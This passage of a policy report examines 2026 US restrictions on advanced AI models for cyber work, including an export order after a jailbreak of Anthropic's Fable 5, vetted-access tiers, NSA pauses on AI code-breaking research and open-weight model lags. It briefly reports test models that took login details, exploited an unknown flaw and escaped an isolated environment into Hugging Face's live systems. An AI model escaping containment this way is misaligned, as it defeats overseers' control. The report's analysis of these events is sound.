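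The order was also poorly matched to the danger from the jailbreak. As written, it left every American free to use Fable 5 and the jailbreak, but cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. It also covered Mythos 5, although the vetted partners using that model had no need to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Fear of foreign spying explains the order's scope better than the jailbreak does. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

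Bad relations between Anthropic and the government made it harder to believe either side. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, denied any connection and said Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the government had approved Fable 5's release.

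### The defenders' letter

On 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Reuters reported more than 80 signatures the next day, and SC Media later counted 126, including senior people from Sophos, Zoom, Adobe and Google. The signers argued that programmers and security teams need AI to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", and said that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

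Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security company, replied that the letter contradicted itself, because losing these two models could not hurt defenders very much if others were nearly as good. The same reasoning also weakens the government's case, since the order could not hurt attackers very much either. The signers' position makes most sense if they meant that other models could do the simple task in Amazon's report, but that Mythos 5 was better at harder work and the order took that away from defenders too.

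Korman also noted that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Fable 5 was deliberately limited as a security tool, and the Glasswing partners had had Mythos 5 for only three days. The 18-day shutdown therefore probably caused only modest direct losses. A permanent order would have caused much larger ones, and when the specialists signed the letter, nobody knew how long the shutdown would last.

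Moussouris made a different argument, that Fable 5 had done what defenders most need from such a model when it found a flaw, repaired it and tested the repair. She wrote that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She had seen the same problem in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates governments' export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists in terms so broad that they also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. She also joked about making a T-shirt with the researchers' prompt, like the ones printed with code and labelled as munitions that opponents of the encryption rules wore in the 1990s.

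Her prediction was partly right. Anthropic was able to close this particular gap with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging, which mostly affected programmers looking after their own code.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that after the shutdown, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as available across borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats this and two similar launches as responses to the order. Since developing a model takes far longer than a day, the order probably affected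 Z.ai's timing and advertising more than its plans.

### Vetted release after June

OpenAI had chosen broader vetted access than Anthropic. In April it planned to offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

In late June, while Anthropic's models were under export controls, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not how the company wanted to release models in the long term. The White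 House cleared the model for general release in early July.

Spencer Fane argues that the order against Anthropic made the government's voluntary scheme coercive in practice. Companies must have found it harder to refuse a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before Anthropic shut down its models, so fear of a similar order cannot fully explain its cooperation.

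In August OpenAI divided its vetted access into two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, but the model is still trained to avoid helping with risky tasks. Daybreak Red provides a specially trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for research into flaws and authorized test attacks. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, the ordinary public version completed 1.5 percent, the Blue version 2 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95 percent. Blue access therefore made almost no difference to this advanced work, though OpenAI says it helps with everyday defence. When OpenAI released the more powerful GPT-6 Astra in September, vetted Daybreak users got it first.

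Anthropic meanwhile found a way to share some of Mythos 5's abilities without giving people the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a particular result, such as a suggested fix or an alert. Customers can't prompt the model directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This should help defenders who mainly need fixes, but not those who have to test an unusual system by attacking it.

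On 6 October Anthropic reorganized direct access into three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Level | Intended users | Individuals can apply? | Maximum approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Yes | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Teams whose main job is authorized test attacks | No | 75 per organization | 2 weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
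| Specialized Access | Teams testing critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | No | 25 per organization | None |

All three levels include Mythos models, with different safeguards. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must confirm that they meet certain security standards. Anthropic normally keeps data on how vetted users work with the models so it can look for misuse. Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government review each application together.

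In April, roughly 50 organizations had access to a Mythos model. By October, an independent researcher could apply for access and might get an answer in two days. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and a rejected applicant must wait seven days to reapply. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current vetted version and the public Fable 5.2 still share an underlying model, though the public version has more safeguards. If another order restricted foreigners' access, identity checks might let Anthropic comply without cutting off every vetted American. For the public version, it would have to start checking ordinary customers' nationality or shut everyone out again.

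## Government control of code-breaking research, 1977 to 1981 and 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic was letting more security teams use Mythos 5. That month it also paused its AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request, according to unnamed sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. The request limited what a company's own researchers could investigate, whereas the June export order had limited who could use a finished model. The NSA had tried to restrain outside researchers once before, from 1977 to 1981, when many of them were university mathematicians and computer scientists.

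### The letter, the secrecy orders and the voluntary review

Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in cryptography research. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and three MIT researchers followed with RSA in 1977.

That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing cryptography papers could violate the export rules on weapons. Officials could treat even a talk inside the United States as an export if foreigners could hear it. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the NSA said he had acted on his own.

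Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor in court but was less sure it could defend students, so Hellman himself presented the work of his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. At MIT, the inventors of RSA had offered to mail their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They held back thousands of copies for several months while lawyers studied the warning. They then mailed the copies, and the government prosecuted nobody.

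Officials had more power over inventors who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks that publishing it would harm national security. Disobeying can mean two years in prison. In April 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device. So did Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had designed a voice scrambler. Both cases reached the press, and officials lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The act did not cover researchers who published without seeking a patent.

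The export rules were also legally weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers told the president's science adviser that using the rules to stop private researchers from publishing was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Patel reached much the same conclusion in the Bernstein case 18 years later.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, responded by arguing the agency's case in public, which his predecessors had not done. In a 1978 interview with *Science* and a speech the following January, he said open research could damage the country. A foreign government might learn from a published paper that its ciphers were weak and replace ones the NSA was reading, or it might learn how to attack American ciphers. Inman could hardly give examples without causing the harm he wanted to prevent, so researchers had to take much of this on trust. But he was right that some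 secrets were valuable. The NSA and IBM were then withholding an attack that would have worked on many ciphers, though not on DES.

Congress never passed a law for cryptography as strict as the one for nuclear weapons research. According to the National Research Council, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even if that person was a private scientist with no government funding. A court relied on that law to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though the article used only public sources. The court lifted its order after a newspaper published similar information.

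The NSA also sought influence through research funding. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, applied for a grant from the National Science Foundation. The NSA offered to take over the funding of all unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund the work.

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group whose members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's top lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial of voluntary review. An author would send the NSA a paper before publishing it, and the agency would promptly mark anything it wanted changed and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. If the author and the agency disagreed, an advisory committee could give its opinion, but the author could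 still publish. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary limits would hamper research that people needed to protect their data.

The National Research Council dates the review procedure from 1980 and wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect. The NSA had requested only a few changes, and the council saw no lasting harm to academic research. This suggests that the review was fairly harmless, but also that it kept very little secret.

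The NSA's review of cryptography papers before publication faded mainly because researchers did not have to submit their papers and more and more of them worked outside the United States. In 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order against three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir, for a method of proving identity that they had already presented at conferences. Officials withdrew the order within weeks. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle, who then worked there, describing new ciphers. Xerox agreed, but John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. By the 1990s the government was putting far more effort into controlling products than papers.

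### The findings of 2026 and the official warnings

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems, which handle classified or other sensitive government information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately made such discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly informed the government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods.

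Neither the NSA nor the companies named the affected systems, so outside experts looked for clues. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) identifies the clearest clue as a list of methods that the NSA told operators to look for. The list included elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, so it covered P-256, a smaller curve that much of the internet uses to agree on keys and sign data. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that the list did not mention RSA. Schneier later added that a source he considered reliable had told him P-256 was broken.

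Cryptographers call a system "broken" when an attack takes less work than they expected, even if the attack is still impractical. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve needs about 2^128 steps. Suppose a new method needed only 2^100, or 268 million times fewer. If each step took as long as one key trial on EFF's 1998 machine, a million such machines would still need about 450,000 years. Nobody has published the actual number of steps. It could be too large for a practical attack or small enough for a government with a great many computers, and Schneier's source doesn't settle which.

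VandeHei (2026) gives a more worrying account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming his sources. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public statements ranged from urgent to reassuring.

| Date | Source | Description of the threat |
|---|---|---|
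| 2 December | NSA | "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, together with quantum computing |
| 2 December | ONCD, NSA, and CISA | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | UK cybersecurity officials | "no immediate threat" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

(ONCD is the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The British wording comes from a news report quoted in Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.)

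The NSA issued an alarming statement and joined a calmer one on the same day. The two are compatible. The agency's own warning was for operators who may have to keep secrets for decades, and it covered the danger from future quantum computers as well as the new findings. The joint statement was about whether the AI findings put the public at risk now. But a hospital or small company reading both would have struggled to decide how quickly to act, and better-informed people gave conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the move a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

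Many people also confused the secret findings with papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), explains that Anthropic's proposed attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. NIST (2026) reviewed the published research and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

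### The pauses and the proposed rules

The evidence for the pauses is weaker than for the findings because it comes almost entirely from unnamed sources. Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. Other news outlets had already reported the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions. OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement of 5 December, which does not mention a pause.

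The proposed rules rest on the same two people. They said the NSA was considering three measures and had shared them with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings from AI code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

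Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended these measures as formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly adopted part of the third measure, saying they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

These rules would go well beyond the 1981 review, in which authors chose whether to send the NSA a finished paper and could reject its advice. A clearance rule would limit who could do the research. The government normally gives clearances only to citizens, while American AI companies employ experts from many countries. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to see it. The June export order, which covered Anthropic's foreign employees, was already an example of how a nationality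 rule could divide a research team.

Seeing the findings first would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because it protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, and may be able to use the same weaknesses to do so. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found, and outsiders can't tell. A first-look rule would be easier to trust if another body, such as NIST, received the findings at the same time.

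Companies also have less freedom to refuse than Hellman had. He needed a lecture hall and his university's support. Frontier AI companies need data centres, government contracts and, in practice, the government's goodwill when they release a model. After the June order, even a polite request puts some pressure on them. Soghoian writes that the NSA has "shut down" the research, which goes further than the news reports, but "voluntary" would understate the pressure on the companies.

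### Who should decide, and who else could find the same results

On a 6 December podcast, Sam Altman of OpenAI defended the government's role. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that officials were right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. He said encryption was a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. His support matters because the controls burden his company too, though it also has reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

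The companies' research could produce a method of attack years before most people have replaced the cryptography it works on. That risk is a stronger argument for a pause than the government's interest in secrecy. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. A thief could use a copied proof or program as well as its discoverers could. If the companies stop before they have a practical attack, there is less to steal.

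Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but not slower research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people's confidence in cryptography, although her argument doesn't depend on that interest. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports her argument, and a third group with a similar model might well do the same.

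Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Schneier expects OpenAI's restrictions on its own researchers to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only about 90 days behind American ones.

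A gap of 90 days between general-purpose models doesn't mean a Chinese company would find the same weakness 90 days later. It would have to look in the right place, and it might have less computing power for turning a weakness into a working attack. Still, nobody should count on the pause for years of safety.

The delay is worth having if people use it to replace vulnerable cryptography. But stopping the research can also keep defenders from learning about weaknesses, a drawback that the export controls of the 1990s, also meant to gain time, did not have. The NSA could issue its December warning only because AI companies had looked for weaknesses and reported them. If they had stopped in the spring, defenders might have learned of the problem much later, perhaps from an attack.

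Castro (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He warns that limiting researchers' ability to find flaws could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, and cites the flaw that Matt Blaze found in Clipper.

His argument is much stronger for the new standards than for the old ones. Once officials have decided to replace an elliptic curve, a better attack on it would help a thief a great deal but give defenders little information they can act on, except about how fast to move. Research on post-quantum cryptography could reveal a hidden flaw in a new standard before everyone moves to it. A pause limited to research on attacking the old systems would therefore keep most of the benefit and remove much of the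 danger. The public reports do not make clear whether the NSA's request makes this distinction.

### Why the remedy has to reach everyone

Post-quantum cryptography was already the planned replacement for RSA and elliptic curves, because a large enough quantum computer could break both using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. The main new standard for agreeing on keys hides a secret in a set of equations with small errors.

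The errors matter because even a small one can lead to the wrong solution. If 2*x* + 3*y* = 13 and *x* + *y* = 5, school algebra gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. If the 13 is changed to 14, the same algebra gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, which is wrong. The real standard has hundreds of unknowns and adds random errors throughout. The owner of the secret can allow for the errors, but nobody knows a practical way for an outsider to remove them, even with a quantum computer.

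Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because cryptographers have studied these standards for less time than the old ones, so AI might find flaws in them too. One protection is a hybrid, in which two programs agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with the new method, then mix them into a single key, so that an attacker has to break both methods. Valsorda pointed out that the NSA now accepts a common hybrid that includes a 256-bit curve, contrary to its earlier recommendations. He took this as a sign of how urgently the agency wanted people to move.

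An organization can't finish this change alone. A bank that installs the new method still has to use the old one with customers whose phones don't support the new one. While it does, a software mistake may let an attacker force new phones back to the old method, as the FREAK and Logjam attacks did with export-grade keys. The bank is fully protected only when it can turn the old method off.

Large companies can make much of the switch for everyone else. Chrome began using a hybrid method of agreeing on keys by default in 2024, and most of its users never had to make a decision. Google and Mozilla brought forward further changes after the December warning. But the new method doesn't replace the digital signatures that identify websites and approve software updates, which need new certificates and often new equipment. Some devices can't be updated at all, and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant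 encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later.

Moving to new cryptography is usually slow. The NSA once estimated that a new algorithm could take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. In 2022 it aimed to finish by 2035, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Both companies have money, expert staff and fairly new equipment, and a water company or a small hospital is unlikely to move as quickly.

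The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt when they can. If they recorded the exchange that set up a key, replacing the system next year won't protect the messages encrypted with that key, so some of the damage may already be irreversible. An attacker who learns to forge signatures, however, can't go back and impersonate a website last year. This is a good reason to replace the methods for agreeing on keys before the methods for signing, especially for medical records and state secrets that must stay private for decades.

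If the companies published a practical attack before most systems had changed, anyone with enough computing power could use it against the rest. Attackers might read recorded messages, impersonate websites or sign malicious software as if it came from a legitimate maker. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw for all its users within days. A weakness in a shared mathematical method affects thousands of products from different makers, so the usual practice of publishing details after about 90 days would be reckless.

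Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian fears a rushed replacement, without the years of planning and testing before 2000 that went into repairing software that stored years as two digits. Hurried changes can take important systems down. Reuters reported a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, after the December warning. Organizations that don't know which methods are weak also can't tell which systems to replace first.

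Officials could reduce these drawbacks by naming the affected methods and saying roughly how much work an attack takes, without publishing the attack. Naming the methods would show rivals where to look, but they already have a strong hint from the NSA's list of methods to check for. Soghoian would also have the government brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA as its main spokesperson. He considers the NSA too widely distrusted for that role, and its part in Dual_EC gives people reason to doubt even its good advice.

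## Can access to defensive AI be restricted, and at what cost?

Christopher Soghoian's point that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics applies well to a code-breaking method, which might fill a few pages, but less well to a leading AI model. Unlike the encryption that officials tried to limit in the 1990s, such a model takes a great deal of money and scarce equipment to train, and a company can let people use it without giving them a copy.

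### Files, chips and services

A competent programmer can write AES from its published description in a few hundred lines and run it on almost any computer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey article on what the June export order means for other countries. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which still fits on a portable drive. Running it is harder, because the parameters have to sit in fast memory, and just holding them would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each.

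| | Strong encryption | A leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few pages of code | Up to several terabytes |
| Hardware | Almost any computer | Thousands of scarce chips to train it, perhaps dozens to run it |
| What users get | The program itself | Usually only answers from the maker's computers; the whole model if it is open-weight |
| Who can build one | One skilled programmer, from a published design | A small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese |
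| When rivals match it | Foreign products were on sale while the controls applied | Within about two to eight months, on recent estimates |

AI needs chips, which gives governments something to control that they lacked in the crypto wars. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent. Yet Chinese companies made the best open-weight models of 2026 with about a seventh of America's computing power. Smugglers supply some of the chips they lack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that US prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months.

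Chips also become less of an obstacle once a model exists. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research collection, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

The largest difference from encryption is that most leading AI models are services. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours because customers had never received a copy of the model. Clipper's designers wanted similar control, but buyers had the chip itself, so Blaze could test forgeries on his own card for as long as he liked. The developer of a closed model can watch for such probing, improve its safeguards and ban the user. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights.

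### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests. They find the closed models that scored about as well as the best open-weight one and count the months between them. The research group Epoch AI and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have measured general ability this way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, as does an Epoch AI estimate reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The newest figures come from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

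| Estimate (2026) | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Average of the leaders since January | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

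The estimates differ partly because they measure the gap differently. AISI counts the time between the two models' release dates. Raschka's 93 days and the October estimate count up to the day of writing, so the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. This makes it hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI thinks it is closing for hacking, since open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

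How far open models trail closed ones also depends on the test. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step network attack, while the leading American models got past step 28. In another test, the models tried to write exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The best closed models exploited about 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious result, which Kimi K3 never achieved. The testers had switched off some of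 the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of those models.

An average lag of a few months can therefore hide a large gap on the hardest attacks. But that gap may not last long. In July AISI warned that past lags were no guide to whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who has long defended open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos's threshold "by all measures", though it scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. By then the best closed models had reached 171.

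When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it gained roughly six months before anyone could download a model nearly as good. By comparison, the 40-bit limit on encryption keys held in most people's browsers for about five years.

These estimates compare published models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. If those companies stopped, criminals would have to use older or weaker models, but the Chinese government might lose nothing. A restriction can therefore work against only some adversaries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Banning it would deny attackers very little while they can download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

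### Theft and imitation

A company that keeps its model to itself still has to stop people from stealing the file. A large file is easier to protect. Copying 2.8 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes more than six hours, so a company can cap the data leaving its network and look for unusually large transfers. These measures would have been useless for Clipper's keys, which were ten bytes each.

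Vetting users does little to protect a model once they can download its weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. There is much less public evidence about theft from companies that never hand out their weights, and the best recent evidence about their defences is indirect. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defences that fail to contain a model may also fail to stop an intruder from stealing its weights, though nobody was stealing OpenAI's weights in this incident.

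A rival can copy a model without breaking in, through a method called distillation. It sends the model an enormous number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused DeepSeek and other foreign companies of this. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* says that DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1 in training its own model. It is unclear how much distillation helps a rival, because the rival still needs chips and a capable model to start from, and can learn only what appears in the answers.

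Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came within five points of Mythos Preview's score, even though only approved organizations could use Mythos Preview and Z.ai had no ordinary way to collect its answers. Z.ai may have learned from other, publicly available models, but withholding Mythos Preview seems to have done little to stop a competitor from reaching similar ability.

### What people conclude about control

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, suggested that researchers assess the risks before publishing, and that a company could offer a model's abilities over the internet without releasing the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic now work this way. But one capable developer can undo the others' caution by publishing its model's weights, and several developers have published theirs.

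*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) draws on nuclear weapons policy. It proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track bomb material, and protect the weights of powerful models from theft by terrorists. The comparison works well for chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories. It works less well for weights because, unlike uranium, they can be copied, so a government that recovers a stolen model can't know how many copies remain.

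*Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, accepts that some models may be too dangerous to publish but rejects export controls as the remedy. A developer can't check the nationality of everyone who downloads a file without ending open access, and controls on foreigners do nothing about misuse at home. The article instead proposes that developers assess each model and give the riskiest ones only to vetted researchers, with independent oversight. This would have avoided the problem with the June order, which left every American free to use the jailbreak, but it would still not bind a developer in another country.

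Gomes argues that restriction can make matters worse by pushing people towards tools nobody monitors. He cites the chip smuggling and a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both are good evidence that people evade rules, but they don't show how many people obey them. In the 1990s most people kept the convenient 40-bit browser, as William Crowell of the NSA had expected.

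Crowell's argument is weaker for AI because the alternative to a restricted model can also be convenient. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anybody can download. A security team that is denied a closed model can therefore use an open-weight model comparable to the closed models of a few months earlier, for less money, and so can a criminal. The argument still holds for the newest abilities, for which no open-weight substitute exists yet.

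Gomes proposes building controls into chips so that they could report or limit what people run on them, with an international body playing a role like the nuclear inspectorate's. This could restore some control over models that anyone can download. But it resembles Clipper, a chip that encrypted its owner's communications while letting the authorities decrypt them, and it would not affect chips already in use.

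Companies that favour open weights tend to emphasise their benefits and say less about whether control is possible. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) called open weights an important part of a strong American AI industry because they make advanced AI more widely available and easier to adapt. Microsoft stands to gain from the spread of open-weight models because it rents out the computers on which many customers would run them.

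The US government has put most of its oversight effort into closed models, which are the easiest to supervise. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk do not appear to cover open-source models so far.

### Are model weights speech?

EFF, which represented Daniel Bernstein in the encryption case, thinks the principle that code is speech should count against export controls on AI too. It argues that people need access to such tools to express themselves, and that officials can easily abuse export controls without clear standards.

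Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, rejects the parallel for weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He reasons that the Bernstein judges protected source code because cryptographers read it to learn one another's ideas. Nobody reads weights that way, he argues, because they are billions of numbers that mean nothing even to an expert until a computer runs them. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing it over may be the best way to explain how it works.

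Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, much as the government could not ban a video game. He thinks this rarely applies because most people use models that run on a company's computers. Second, somebody might publish weights as a protest, but the government could still restrict that for an important reason unrelated to the message.

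In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis disagrees about what a language model's weights are. He says they are data, and that the instructions are in the separate program that runs them. The data represent a huge collection of human writing, which people chose and weighted, as an editor chooses articles. A photograph stored on a computer is also unreadable until a program decodes it, but it is still speech. On this view, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule to restrict weights, though Paradis accepts that national security rules sometimes pass that test.

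His photograph is a good answer to the claim that unreadable data can't be speech. It is less persuasive about purpose, because decoding a photograph reproduces the picture its maker wanted people to see, while running a model produces text or a working exploit that nobody wrote.

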